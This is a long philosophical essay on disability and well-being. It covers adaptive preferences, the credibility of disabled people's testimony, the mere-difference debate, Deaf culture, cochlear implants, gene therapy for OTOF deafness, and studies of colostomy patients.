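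The two objections work best together. Someone who doubts disabled people's testimony because people adapt to their circumstances must also doubt nearly everyone else's. If she limits her doubt to disabled people on the grounds that disability is bad, she needs independent evidence that it is.

Neither objection removes the earlier worry that a person with only one option might say she was content with it, whatever it was like. That worry doesn't depend on assuming that disability is bad, but it also applies to people who aren't disabled.

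Barnes also thinks that discounting disabled people's testimony can wrong them. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credit than they deserve, as when police officers disbelieve a man because he is black. This harms him as someone who knows things and can tell others about them. Barnes argues that disabled speakers often suffer the same injustice when others dismiss what they say about their lives.

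In *Confessions of a Bitter Cripple*, an essay she wrote while finishing the book, Barnes says that philosophy colleagues worry she is too personally invested in disability to be objective about it. They don't have the same worry about non-disabled philosophers, who are just as invested in not being disabled. If she gets angry at a remark about disabled people, listeners assume she is bitter about her body. They can therefore dismiss a disabled speaker's cheerfulness as adaptation and her anger as bitterness.

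Doubting disabled people's testimony isn't always unjust, and Barnes doesn't claim that they are infallible. She argues partly from history. People have often dismissed what marginalised groups said about their own lives, including gay people in the 1950s and transgender people in the 1980s. Those dismissals were often mistaken and did serious harm. Barnes concludes that we need very good reasons to reject what the disability rights movement says, and that finding it counterintuitive isn't one. The research on affective forecasting supports her conclusion, because it shows how badly healthy people imagine life with some of these conditions.

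### Hermits and other minorities

Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, sympathises with Barnes but thinks she overstates her case. A doubter who believes that blindness is bad and that being gay isn't will use adaptation to explain away a blind woman's testimony but not a gay person's. The doubter can't prove to the blind woman that blindness is bad, but people often hold reasonable beliefs they couldn't prove to someone who disagrees.

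Barnes can answer that, given the history, such a belief needs better support than intuition. But Marsh points out that the argument from history applies more widely than Barnes may want. Hermits with neither the desire nor the capacity to enjoy other people's company might say that this is just another way of being different. Many people would think the hermits are missing something important, but the hermits could reply that the majority has been wrong about minorities before. Anyone who accepts this argument from disabled people but not from hermits needs a further reason, and it's hard to find one that the hermits would accept.

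The labourer, who sees nothing wrong with being unable to read, raises the same difficulty. Powerful people have often ignored what the poor say about their own lives, which is a good reason to ask him and listen carefully to his answer. But he would still be answering without knowing what reading is like.

Marsh offers two other reasons to believe disabled people. One is that it is inconsistent to doubt a blind woman's contentment while trusting one's own. If ordinary psychological processes can hide from disabled people how badly their lives are going, the same processes are at work in everyone else. Most people are optimists, and everyone's life contains illness, disappointment and eventually the loss of everyone they love.

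His other reason is moral risk. If we dismiss someone who is right about her own life, we hurt and insult her, so we should be slow to dismiss her when we aren't sure. This is a good reason to be careful about what we say and do, but unlike the argument from consistency, it isn't evidence that she is right.

### What testimony can and can't establish

People can mean quite different things when they speak well of disability. Marsh separates three claims:

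1. I value being disabled and wouldn't wish my disability away.
2. My disability doesn't make me worse off, or wouldn't in a just society.
3. Physically disabled people in general are no worse off than other people, or wouldn't be in a just society.

A speaker has much authority about the first claim. If a blind woman says she likes being blind, a stranger who imagines her life as a nightmare has no basis to correct her. Marsh thinks that even failing to believe her would usually be unjust.

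To make the second claim, she has to compare her life with one she may never have lived. Marsh, who teaches philosophy in Minnesota, feels confident that he would have been less happy as a lawyer in Australia, but admits he probably doesn't know this. Someone blind from birth has a similar problem when she says she would have been no better off with sight, and so does a sighted man who says he would have been less happy if born blind.

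People who became disabled as adults are better placed to compare the two, because they remember life without the disability. But they may overrate that earlier life, as the dialysis patients seem to have done. The paralysed woman might also be right that her life now is as good as her old one, and still be worse off over her lifetime because the first year after the injury was terrible.

Not all testimony depends on such comparisons. The encyclopedia quotes Connie Panzarino, an art therapist who was mostly paralysed and needed assistants to reposition her every twenty minutes. She ran her own practice, served on several boards, travelled, had a lover, and took a blender to restaurants so that she could eat lobster with her friends. A listener can see that her life contained work, love and friendship without trusting her judgment of her own happiness. If an objective list theory is right,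 this is useful evidence. It shows that a severe disability need not rule out these goods, though not that Panzarino would have had no more of them without her disability.

The third claim is the hardest to support, partly because disabled people disagree about it. Harriet McBryde Johnson, a disability rights lawyer, wrote that disabled people are not worse off in any meaningful sense. The philosopher Eric Steinhart says that his disabilities, which include depression and osteoarthritis, would not be good in any way even if all stigma disappeared. Ellen Painter Dollar, who has brittle bones, likes her life but hates her disability, because bones aren't supposed to crack under the weight of a laptop. If disabled people deserve belief when they speak well of disability, the same applies to testimony like Steinhart's and Dollar's. Marsh complains that Barnes spends almost no time on such testimony.

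Both kinds of testimony could be accurate. Suppose that a certain disability makes no difference to the overall well-being of 90 people out of 100, and lowers that of the other 10 by three points on a ten-point scale. The average change is

(90 × 0 + 10 × −3) ÷ 100 = −0.3.

Ninety of the hundred could truthfully say that their disability hadn't made them worse off, and a survey would still find a lower average. The harm view would then be true of the average but false in Crawley's version, since any one person would probably be no worse off. To choose between the views, we need to know how the effects are spread among people, which neither an average nor a collection of memoirs can show.

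The condition about a just society adds a difficulty. If people say they are no worse off even now, this supports the mere-difference view quite directly, because ending ableism would presumably not make things worse for them. But people who say they are worse off have to judge how much of the loss would remain in a just society, which nobody has seen. Philosophers don't agree on what such a society would have to provide. The encyclopedia adds that there might be many ways to build one, and that the same disability might be harmful in some and harmless in others.

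### If disability is neutral, is it wrong to cause it?

Some philosophers have tried to refute the mere-difference view without relying on anyone's testimony. They argue that if disability were only a difference, it would be permissible to make someone disabled, and that since it obviously isn't, disability must be more than a difference. Peter Singer, Jeff McMahan and John Harris have all used versions of this argument, as have Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu, Barnes's most persistent critics.

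Barnes (2014), in *Valuing Disability, Causing Disability*, replies that causing disability can be wrong for other reasons. One is that people shouldn't drastically change someone else's body without permission. Another is transition costs, the pain and disruption of learning a new way of living. The person may also never come to like the new life. Similarly, it would be wrong to move a family overnight, without asking them, to a country where people live just as well. Barnes therefore holds that becoming disabled can be a serious harm even if being disabled is not.

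Kahane and Savulescu look for cases where these reasons don't apply. In one, a woman is unknowingly about to do something that may disable her, and a bystander who could warn her says nothing. The bystander hasn't interfered with her, but Barnes has no trouble explaining why the silence is wrong, because the woman would still face the transition costs, and people should prevent serious harms when they easily can.

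Their other case is more difficult. A natural process is about to make a foetus disabled, and someone could stop it. The foetus has no established way of life to lose, so there are no transition costs of the usual kind, and stopping the process looks more like interference than letting it continue. Barnes says that the mere-difference view doesn't require any particular answer, since the answer also depends on other questions, such as whether allowing something to happen is morally different from causing it. That is true, but it doesn't explain why so many people think we should step in. *Why Inflicting Disability is Wrong*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, agrees with Barnes that inflicting disability is wrong but concludes that, in a number of cases, transition costs and non-interference don't explain why.

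Kahane and Savulescu also imagine a pregnant woman who takes thalidomide for morning sickness, knowing that it will deform her child's limbs. Barnes agrees that this would be wrong but says it is a poor example, because about 40% of the babies born with the drug's effects died within a year. But we can imagine a drug that affects only the limbs. Barnes can object to it as interference, though the same objection would apply to a drug that gave ordinary limbs to a foetus developing without them. She replies that the drug that deforms limbs may still be worse, because it exposes the child to prejudice. That difference would disappear in a society without prejudice, and many people would still think that only the drug that deforms limbs was wrong.

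Barnes suspects that they think so because they already believe disability is bad. If so, their reaction can't independently support that belief. Kahane and Savulescu answer that philosophers regularly test theories against such reactions. For example, we may reject utilitarianism because it could require torturing an innocent person, whether or not utilitarians share our horror. Barnes accepts this as a general method, but thinks that the history of error about marginalised groups makes it unsafe here.

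Someone undecided can reasonably give the intuition some weight, but not much, because it probably depends on imagining the child's life, and outsiders are often bad at that.

### Fewer options

Kahane and Savulescu argue more directly that disability tends to leave people with fewer good options even without prejudice. Barnes replies that disability can also create options, and that having fewer doesn't always make a life worse. In Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge has far more opportunities than his clerk Bob Cratchit, but few people would say Scrooge is better off.

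Adrienne Asch and David Wasserman reply more fully that people can get the important goods of life in many different ways, and most have more ways available than they use. Someone who can't see paintings can get as much from music. McMahan objects that if each disability were neutral, having all of them at once would be neutral too, which is absurd. But this doesn't follow. A town with five bridges may manage perfectly well without one but be in serious trouble if it loses all five.

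The bridge analogy also supports part of the objection. Even if traffic flows equally well in both towns, a town with four bridges would be worse affected by losing one than a town with five. Likewise, a blind man who loves music may be as happy as his sighted neighbour, but he would lose more than his neighbour would by going deaf. This is a reason to accept a modest harm view, on which disability makes a good life somewhat less secure.

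In *No Mere Difference*, DeVidi and Klausen (2017) object to Barnes's description of disability as a natural part of human diversity that people should celebrate. They argue that the mere-difference view has serious problems as an account of what disability is, and that it could have worrying consequences if advocates use it as a strategic exaggeration. Marsh mentions one such danger, that too rosy a picture could lead to disabled people losing resources and accommodations. Barnes doesn't regard her view as an exaggeration, and she supports research into cures for people who want them, but a hostile official could easily quote her out of context.

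### Different people, different places

Stephen Campbell and Joseph Stramondo argued in 2017 that the relationship between disability and well-being is too complicated for either side's simple claims. They think most disabilities are neither good nor bad in themselves. But disabilities are high-impact traits, meaning they affect what people do, whom they meet and how others treat them. The effects on well-being can be large, and either good or bad. A spinal injury that ends a mountain guide's career might change little in a translator's working day. But the translator may still be worse off than the guide if she lives on the third floor of a building without a lift.

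This is compatible with the lower averages that surveys find. Campbell and Stramondo can allow that a disabled person picked at random is probably somewhat worse off. But an average is a poor reason to disbelieve a particular woman's account of how her life is going, since she knows a great deal about it that the average leaves out. Averages are more useful to a health planner, who must decide for thousands of people without hearing from each of them.

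In *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, Stramondo (2021) observes that both mainstream bioethicists and those who write from a disability perspective sometimes say that adaptation distorts disabled people's judgments of their own lives. He argues that neither of the usual accounts of adaptive preferences, which define them by a failure of autonomy or by being bad for the person who holds them, supports such a blanket claim from either group.

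Both accounts have to proceed case by case, because knowing that this woman is paralysed is not enough to apply either one. To find a failure of autonomy, we need to know how she came to value her life. To find that her preference is bad for her, we need to know what her life is like and what else she could have.

### Believing someone and owing them something

Barnes's criticism of Nussbaum matters for theories of justice that use a list of central capabilities. If the list includes things that disabled people can't do, anyone who flourishes without those capabilities seems to be evidence against it. The capability theorist must either shorten the list or dismiss that person's testimony. An early version of Nussbaum's list included the use of all five senses, which implied that no blind or deaf person could flourish. She later changed this to being able to use the senses, which people can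 do without sight or hearing.

Begon agrees that it would be insulting to ignore disabled people just because they are content. But she thinks Barnes goes too far if every such preference must help decide what people are entitled to.

Begon's distinction between what is good for someone and what others owe them also helps address the worry that praising disabled lives will reduce support for disabled people. An employer who turns away all wheelchair users wrongs the paralysed woman even if she is happy without a job.

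Begon also notes that how reliable someone's testimony is may depend on what we ask. A woman might know that everyone should be able to get around their own city, but be so used to planning her day around broken lifts that she doesn't notice she can't. Her satisfaction would then be misleading, but asking her where she would go if all the lifts worked might get a much more useful answer.

In Begon's view, discounting a preference in this way doesn't have to insult the person who holds it. That person's circumstances may have left them with too few options, and they may have responded rationally. Nearly everyone also has some preferences whose real causes they don't know, so having one doesn't mean a person's mind is defective.

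People who reject an item on the list altogether pose a harder problem. In *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, Begon contrasts a celibate monk with asexual people. The monk gives up sex but can agree that everyone should have the opportunity for it. Some asexual people think the opportunity itself is unimportant and their lives are complete without it. The same disagreement can arise over disability. A man born without the use of his legs may want every building in his city to have a ramp, but see no reason for anyone to consider walking necessary for a good life.

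## Deafness: cochlear implants, gene therapy and choosing a deaf child

Many people born deaf don't think hearing is necessary for a good life. They describe themselves as a minority with its own language and culture, and often write Deaf with a capital D to distinguish this group from people who simply can't hear. The National Association of the Deaf's *Standing Our Ground* (2026) traces the American community's culture to American Sign Language (ASL).

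Linguists have recognised since William Stokoe's work in 1960 that sign languages have their own vocabularies and grammars. American Sign Language and British Sign Language are different languages, even though the hearing people around both groups speak English. People usually acquire a culture from their parents, but more than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, so most learn to sign and acquire Deaf culture from other deaf people, often at school.

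How much deafness limits a person depends partly on whether the people around them sign. The anthropologist Nora Groce studied Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts where about 1 in 155 people were born deaf in the nineteenth century. Hearing islanders signed too, and deaf people worked, married and took part in local affairs much like anyone else. Deafness would still bring some disadvantages if everyone signed, since a deaf person couldn't hear a shout from behind.

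Many Deaf people have never been able to hear, which affects whether their contentment with deafness counts as an adaptive preference. Elster's fox wants the grapes first and turns against them when he can't reach them. A woman born deaf into a signing family may never have wanted to hear, in which case she had no frustrated desire to get rid of. Some deaf children do long to hear, especially if nobody at home signs, and some of them may later talk themselves out of it. But we can't assume this has happened whenever a deaf adult says she is glad to be deaf.

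She could still be wrong about what she is missing. Like the labourer who has never read a page, she can't compare the two conditions from experience, and she might have been content with deafness even if hearing were better for her. But signing gives her most of what other people get from speech, while the labourer has to walk four miles to find out what is in his letters.

People who lose their hearing as adults have experienced both hearing and deafness, and some miss hearing badly. An anonymous writer in The Limping Chicken (2024), a British deaf news site, suddenly lost their hearing at 47 and was still grieving eight years later. The writer had tried to get to know the deaf community but mostly felt shunned or ignored. This account is good evidence about going deaf in middle age, but much weaker evidence about growing up deaf among people who sign.

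### What an implant does

A cochlear implant bypasses the hair cells that normally turn sound into nerve signals. A processor behind the ear picks up sound and sends a coded signal through the skin to a receiver. A thin strip of electrodes, usually 12 to 22 of them, then stimulates the auditory nerve from inside the cochlea, the spiral part of the inner ear. A healthy ear has about 3,500 inner hair cells, so the implant provides a much coarser signal. In *Patient perspectives on the need for improved hearing rehabilitation*, a survey of 81 German adults with implants, respondents most wanted to understand speech better against background noise, and they also wanted to appreciate music more.

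Adults who used to hear can match the implant's signal to words they already know. A child born deaf has to learn to hear and learn a language at the same time, and the brain becomes less able to do this with age. Sharma, Dorman and Spahr (2002) measured how quickly the brain responded to sound in 104 deaf children with implants. Children who had gone without hearing for no more than about three and a half years usually developed normal response times within months, but most of those who had gone without it for more than seven years did not.

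Implants help a great deal on average. Niparko and colleagues (2010) followed 188 children who received implants before they were five. The children's scores for understanding speech rose by about 10.4 points a year, compared with the 5.4 predicted from their progress before surgery. But after three years, they still scored lower on average than hearing children of the same age.

Outcomes also vary widely around the averages. In *Early Sign Language Exposure and Cochlear Implantation Benefits* (2017), Geers and colleagues followed 97 American children who had received implants by about age three. Near the end of elementary school, over 70% of the children whose families had not signed with them had spoken language normal for their age, compared with 39% of those whose families had signed for three years or more.

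### Whether children with implants should also sign

Some specialists advise parents not to sign with a child who has an implant, because they think signing takes time and attention away from learning to listen. The figures from Geers and colleagues seem to support this advice.

*Language acquisition for deaf children* (Humphries and colleagues, 2012) argues that this advice is dangerous. Children need regular contact with a language they can fully perceive in their first few years, and those who don't get it may never become fluent in any language. Nobody can tell beforehand which children will do well with an implant. If parents rely on speech alone and it fails, they may find out only when the best years for learning a first language have nearly passed. The paper therefore recommends teaching every deaf child to sign, whether or not the child has an implant.

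The newer evidence doesn't refute this argument. The children in Geers's study were similar before surgery, but families whose children struggled with speech afterwards had more reason to keep signing, so poor speech could have led to signing rather than the reverse. Most of the signing families also used signs to support spoken English and were not fluent in ASL. The study mainly measured speech, spoken language and reading in English, so a child who was fluent in ASL but behind in spoken English would have counted as a poor result. Among the children whose families didn't sign, almost 30% still did not reach the normal level in spoken language, and these are the children Humphries and colleagues worry about.

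Critics of the advice to sign also point out that hearing parents can't become fluent overnight, but this may matter less than it seems. Caselli, Pyers and Lieberman (2021) found that deaf children of hearing parents developed ASL vocabulary at the normal rate if they were exposed to the language by six months of age. Parents who start that early are probably unusually committed, and vocabulary is only part of a language. Davidson, Lillo-Martin and Chen Pichler (2014) found that children with implants who had signed from birth with deaf parents did about as well in English as hearing children from similar families. The study included only five such children, but it shows that fluent signing need not prevent a child from learning to speak.

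Teaching deaf children to sign seems a sensible precaution, because having no full language could harm them much more than somewhat slower speech. In *New Zealand deaf adults' perspectives on speech-language therapy for deaf children*, Newbury, Lamb and Macrae (2026) interviewed 11 deaf adults who had been through speech therapy and found that these adults wanted children to have a language early and therapists to include both signing and speech.

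### Choosing a deaf child

Sharon Duchesneau and Candy McCullough, a deaf couple in Maryland, wanted a deaf child. Sperm banks turned away donors with hereditary deafness, so the couple asked a friend whose family had been deaf for five generations to donate sperm. Liza Mundy told their story in the *Washington Post Magazine* in 2002, a few months after the birth of their son Gauvin, who was deaf but had a little hearing in one ear. The couple said they would have loved a hearing child too, but thought they could be better parents to a deaf one because they would understand his life. They decided not to give Gauvin a hearing aid and to let him choose when he was older.

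Many people thought Gauvin's parents had harmed him, but it is difficult to say how. If they had chosen a different donor, they would have had a different child instead of Gauvin. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. If his life is worth living, he can't complain that choosing another donor would have made him better off. Deciding against a hearing aid is different because the same boy would have grown up with or without it.

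Britain restricted such choices in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008. Clinics may not choose an embryo or donor with a known genetic abnormality over one without it if the abnormality carries a significant risk of serious disability, illness or other medical condition. A couple may still use an affected embryo if they have no unaffected ones. The government gave deafness as an example of a serious condition in its explanatory notes to the bill, then removed it after deaf campaigners objected. The rule can still apply to deafness because the Act does not define "serious". The rule doesn't apply to a private arrangement with a friend, like the one Duchesneau and McCullough made.

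The campaigners were mostly objecting to a law that ranked deaf embryos below hearing ones, and few wanted to select deaf children themselves. In a British survey of 644 deaf people, published by Middleton and colleagues in 2001, 2% said they would consider testing a pregnancy and ending it if the foetus could hear, while 6% would consider ending it if the foetus was deaf.

### An open future and a shared culture

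One can object that the couple's choice violated Gauvin's rights without claiming that it made him worse off. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future. On his view, a child can't yet choose a career or a religion, but parents must not close off so many possibilities that the child has no real choice later. Dena Davis applied this to deafness in *Genetic Dilemmas and the Child's Right to an Open Future* (1997). She argued that choosing deafness for a child is wrong whether deafness is a disability or a culture. If it is a disability, the parents harm the child, and if it is a culture, they confine the child to a small group of people and a narrow range of careers.

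Levy (2002), in *Deafness, culture, and choice*, also thinks Duchesneau and McCullough made a mistake, but one that calls for compassion rather than condemnation.

Sparrow (2002) replies in *Better Off Deaf* that parents should try to give their children the best lives they can, rather than as many opportunities as possible. Parents close off options all the time. A girl who spends her childhood training as a violinist will probably never be a gymnast, and a family that moves to a remote farm gives up most of what a city offers. A child who shares a language with her parents, and can follow every conversation at dinner, may have a better life than one who has more careers to choose from but is lonely at home.

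This is a good reply to anyone who simply counts options, but it works less well when an option is hard to recover. A girl can give up the violin at eighteen, but someone who has never heard can't easily learn to understand speech at that age. A hearing child of deaf parents can also learn to sign from birth and grow up in both communities, so the child doesn't need to be deaf to share a language with the parents. The parents may want more than a shared language, because a hearing child will never know what it is like to be deaf and may spend less and less time with deaf people as an adult. But many parents have to accept that their children will differ from them in important ways.

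Hearing parents can also appeal to a shared culture, saying just as sincerely that they want a child who speaks their language and enjoys their music. Since most deaf children have hearing parents, a general right to pass on one's culture would support far more implants than it prevented. Parents who don't want an implant for their child need an argument about the child's life, such as that she will have a full language and a community with or without one.

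Others fear that children with implants will end up belonging to neither community. *Impact of Genetic Counseling and Connexin-26 and Connexin-30 Testing on Deaf Identity* describes two studies in which people with implants identified with the hearing world more often than deaf people without them did. But in one study both groups had similar beliefs about Deaf culture, and in the other similar numbers in each group identified with both worlds. These results count against the fear in general, but they can't rule it out for a child who does badly with speech and never learns to sign.

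The Deaf community may also have something to lose. The Deaf philosopher Teresa Blankmeyer Burke argues in *About Us, Without Us* (Impact Ethics, 2015) that people who can't hear have full access to a language only if enough other people sign. If medicine makes the community much smaller, those who remain deaf lose one of the ways they could flourish. Deaf people in Iceland interviewed for *Deaf Identity Under Pressure* said that fewer people took part in their small community as implants became common, and they worried about its future.

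Burke's argument gives a government good reason to pay for signing schools and interpreters, but it is a poor reason to withhold hearing from a particular child, who would go without it to sustain other people's community. It is just as unfair to deny a child support because her parents refused treatment. *Beyond the traditional distinctions of genome editing* reports the view that if deafness became correctable, people who refused to correct it for themselves or their children would lose the right to demand that others pay for costly accommodations. Even if that were true of adults who refuse treatment, it would not be true of a deaf girl who needs an interpreter at school, because she did not make that choice.

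### Being glad afterwards

Suppose the parents of a deaf baby are deciding whether she should have a cochlear implant. They know many Deaf adults who are glad to be deaf. They expect that without the implant their daughter will grow up to be glad too, so they conclude that she should not have it.

Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires*, argues that this doesn't follow, even if the parents are right about how their daughter will feel. Their reasoning relies on a principle like this:

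If you know that you will later reasonably prefer to have done something, you should now prefer to do it.

A similar principle works well for beliefs. If you know that tomorrow, with better evidence, you will reasonably believe it will snow, you may as well believe it now. But people can reasonably become attached to the lives they have. Harman discusses a teenage girl who has a baby she isn't ready to care for, when she could have waited and given a later child a better start. A few years on, she loves her son and can't wish that she had waited, because then he would not exist. There is nothing wrong with her preference, but she still should have waited.

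The deaf daughter may likewise love her language, her friends and the person she has become, and be glad of her parents' decision. She doesn't have to be deceiving herself or settling for what she could get. But if her parents had chosen the implant, she would probably have become attached to that life instead, just as the villagers in the earlier example come to prefer whatever the government decides about their school. Her parents can correctly predict that she will be glad whatever they choose, so the prediction gives them no reason to prefer either choice. Parents who say "she'll thank us for the implant one day" also mistake their child's future gladness for a reason to choose as they did.

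In *Transforming Others* (2015), Dana Howard examines this kind of reasoning when people decide for someone else. Howard objects that the decision may shape the interests and values by which the other person later judges it. Howard thinks later attitudes can supplement a justification for the decision, but the justification must rest on something else.

The more a parent's decision shapes a child's later attitude to it, the weaker that attitude is as evidence that the decision was right. A boy who screams at the dentist will later be glad that his father took him, and his gladness is good evidence because he would have wanted healthy teeth in any case. An implant may change a child's first language, her friends and what she thinks of deafness, so her later gladness is much weaker evidence.

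A difference in how the two groups of grown children felt would be more informative. If nearly everyone with an implant was glad of it, and half of those without one wished they had had it, attachment to one's own life could not explain the difference. Parents would then have some reason to prefer the implant, although the people without implants might be unhappy because nobody had taught them to sign.

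A Deaf adult still has the authority to decide whether to treat her own deafness. If she is glad to be deaf and doesn't want treatment, she is deciding about a life she already has and values. An infant has no such life yet, so her parents can't defer to her preferences and have to judge what would be good for her.

### Gene therapy for OTOF deafness

Gene therapy has recently given some parents another option. Children with two faulty copies of the OTOF gene can't make otoferlin, a protein that hair cells need to pass signals to the auditory nerve. The rest of the ear is usually intact, so surgeons can restore natural hearing by injecting a working copy of the gene into the cochlea. Because the gene is too large to fit in one of the harmless viruses used to carry it, each half goes in a separate virus.

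On 23 April 2026, the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved the first such treatment, Regeneron's Otarmeni. The trial behind the approval included 24 children aged 10 months to 16 years. Of the 20 whose results the FDA could evaluate, 80% heard better after treatment, which doesn't happen in untreated children. IFLScience reports that researchers followed 12 of the children for up to 48 weeks, and five of them reached normal hearing and could hear whispers.

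A larger Chinese trial had similar results. According to *Comorbid Auditory and Visual Dysfunction*, Jiang and colleagues treated 42 people aged from under one to 32 and followed them for up to two and a half years. Thirty-eight (90%) recovered some hearing. Live Science's *Gene therapy improves hearing in 90% of patients with inherited deafness* reports that two of the three adults in the trial responded well, though children improved more.

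Not everyone who responds ends up with good hearing. *Treating Hearing Loss* combined results from 21 patients in three earlier trials. On average, the quietest sound they could detect became 52 decibels quieter. Some could then hear sounds of 20 decibels or less, which counts as normal, but others still needed at least 80 decibels, about as loud as a vacuum cleaner.

These trials show that the treatment improves hearing, but they have not yet shown that it improves patients' lives. The FDA gave Otarmeni accelerated approval and may withdraw it unless further evidence shows that the benefit lasts and that speech and quality of life improve. Kim, Kim and colleagues note in *Preservation of Distortion Product Otoacoustic Emission After Cochlear Implantation in Children* (2026) that the treatment's long-term effects on speech and language are still unclear, whereas the benefits of early implants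 are well established.

Parents may also have to choose between the two treatments, because Otarmeni is not for ears that already have an implant. Giving a child implants in both ears rules out the therapy, but waiting for a better therapy may use up the years when a child learns language most easily. Signing makes waiting less risky because it gives the child a full language in the meantime. Waiting until the child can decide is harder to defend. The Chinese trial showed that treatment can work in adults, but someone who first hears at twenty will probably find it very hard to learn to understand speech.

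For now, few families face this choice. OTOF deafness affects about 50 newborns a year in the United States, according to Gallaudet University's *Human Diversity & Our Shared Future*. Regeneron provides the drug there for free, but families may have to pay for the surgery, according to Contemporary Pediatrics (2026). In August 2026, WMPL's *Children's Wisconsin delivers first FDA-approved gene therapy for genetic hearing loss* reported that the hospital had given what it called the first American treatment outside a trial. As of April, Regeneron was planning to apply for approval in other markets.

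The numbers could grow quickly if similar treatments work for faults in GJB2, the most common genetic cause of deafness in North America and Europe. Gallaudet reports that doctors treated the first child in a GJB2 trial in August 2026. France has authorised another trial, with its first treatments planned for early 2027, according to The Hearing Review's *Sensorion Receives French Regulatory Approval to Initiate HearConnex Gene Therapy Trial* (2026).

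### How Deaf people have responded

Two weeks after the American approval, the National Association of the Deaf said it firmly opposes using gene therapy to change whether people can hear. It compared attempts to eliminate deafness to eugenics and argued that the difficulties of being Deaf come from barriers in society, not from biology. It also complained that parents often decide based on medical information alone, without having met Deaf people.

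The complaint about information is the strongest part of this statement. Hearing parents haven't experienced deafness, and people tend to be bad at predicting what unfamiliar lives are like. Meeting Deaf adults could correct some of the parents' mistakes. But the complaint supports informing parents and letting them choose, and some well-informed parents will still choose the therapy. The claim that society causes all the difficulties is too strong. Martha's Vineyard shows that it causes many of them, but no social change would let a deaf person hear music.

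Gallaudet, the American university for deaf and hard of hearing students, takes a more moderate position. It wants Deaf people to lead decisions about these technologies, and points out that most hereditary deafness causes no pain and doesn't shorten life. But it respects each family's right to choose and acknowledges that some Deaf people welcome gene therapy while others see it as a threat.

British organisations have also disagreed. In May 2024, after media reports that gene therapy had restored a British toddler's hearing, the British Deaf Association rejected talk of a cure, according to The Limping Chicken's *BDA and Rose Ayling-Ellis respond to gene therapy 'cure'* (2024). In *Medical advancements in genetics and interventions to prevent or reduce hearing loss* (2024), the National Deaf Children's Society recognises that families have a right to use such treatments.

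Organisations may not speak for most deaf people, and the results of the few surveys depend heavily on whom the researchers asked. In a 1990s survey of 87 deaf people at a British conference on Deaf culture, 55% thought genetic testing would do more harm than good. People who attend such a conference are likely to have strong ties to the Deaf community. By contrast, 53 people with or at risk of a hereditary hearing loss that usually begins in adulthood were generally willing to join gene therapy trials, even for a treatment that would only slow the loss. Nearly all of them already had symptoms, so they were trying to preserve hearing they were used to.

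Gallaudet plans a national survey on gene therapy and Deaf lives. The survey would be most useful if it recorded when people became deaf, whether they sign, and whether they answered for themselves or for a child. A lifelong signer might refuse treatment for herself but still want it for her baby, and averaging everyone's answers would hide that difference.

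## What happens when the missing option is restored

An option-restoration test checks whether a preference would persist if the missing option became available. As treatments for deafness improve, more deaf adults who say they don't want to hear will be able to refuse a treatment that would let them. Most of us would find that refusal more convincing than contentment with the only life available.

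The idea goes back to Elster's condition that a person must be free to do otherwise. If the fox turned against the grapes only because he couldn't reach them, he should want them again once someone lowers the branch.

The cause that started a preference may not be what sustains it. A woman may come to prefer village life because there is no road out, and after a road opens she may go on preferring it for other reasons, good or bad. If her preference persists, we know only that the lack of a road isn't what sustains it now.

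### Offered, tried, or there from the start

We can ask at least three different questions about a missing option:

- If someone offered it to her, would she still choose what she has?
- If she tried it for long enough to know what it was like, would she go back?
- If it had been there from the start, would she have the preference at all?

How a person responds to a restored option can depend on when it is restored and whether they try it. A labourer who cannot read and has no wish to may turn down a free evening class. If he took the class anyway, he might be very sorry to lose the ability after a year of reading his own letters. If his village had had a school when he was seven, he would probably have grown up wanting to read.

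An offer is the easiest of the three to arrange, but people don't learn from it what they would be getting. Some people with spinal cord injuries choose a colostomy, an operation that lets the bowel empty into a bag, because of chronic bowel problems. *The Joy of Colostomy*, in the wheelchair users' magazine New Mobility, quotes one of them, Pat Miller, whose only regret is not having chosen it 11 years earlier. If asked during those years, Miller would have refused, and that refusal would have been a poor guide to how Miller felt after the operation. The magazine also describes a study in which all but two of the participants said a colostomy had greatly improved their lives. They had all chosen the operation, so we can't assume that everyone who refuses it would be equally pleased with it.

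The question of what someone would have wanted from the start is much harder to answer, and it may be too strict a test. A happily married man might have loved someone else just as much if he had met her first, but this doesn't discredit his love for his wife. Nearly everyone's attachments would fail that test. There may not even be a fact about what a person would have wanted, since schooling could have taken the labourer's life in many directions.

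### Colostomies that surgeons can reverse

Surgeons can reverse some colostomies, which gives patients back the option they had lost. *Misremembering colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 195 people who had had a colostomy, 100 of whom had since had it reversed, and 567 members of the public. In a time trade-off, which asks how many years of life people would give up for full health, former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did. The former patients' answers were close to those of people who had never had one.

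The researchers suggest that former patients misremember life with a colostomy. They may not recall how they felt from day to day, and so fall back on a general belief that a colostomy must have made them miserable. If so, the people who seem best placed to compare the two conditions are partly guessing about one of them. One could instead conclude that current patients have adapted, and that their good opinion of life with a colostomy disappears once they no longer need it.

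Former patients may also remember correctly but have had a worse time than people whose colostomies are permanent. Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Happily Hopeless* (2009), followed 41 patients who said their operation was reversible and 30 who said it was permanent. Some had had an ileostomy, a similar operation on the small intestine. One week, one month and six months after leaving hospital, the patients answered questions about their lives.

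| Average score | After one week | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (1 to 7), permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Life satisfaction (1 to 7), reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 |
| Quality of life (0 to 10), permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Quality of life (0 to 10), reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 |

Only patients with a permanent operation became more satisfied. The small declines in the reversible group could be due to chance, but the difference between the groups' trends was statistically significant on both measures. Leaking bags and similar problems bothered both groups about equally. Smith and colleagues suggest that people who expect to recover may put off the painful work of accepting a loss, or may keep comparing their lives with the better ones they hope to have soon.

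The study was small, and patients were not randomly assigned to the two operations. Cancer was a cause for 18 of the 30 patients in the permanent group but only 7 of the 41 in the reversible group, so some of the permanent group's improvement might have been relief at surviving, although the researchers adjusted for the cause. By six months, only 19 permanent and 14 reversible patients remained in the comparison. Thirteen people had left it because their operations had already been reversed, and those still waiting may have been unhappy about the delay.

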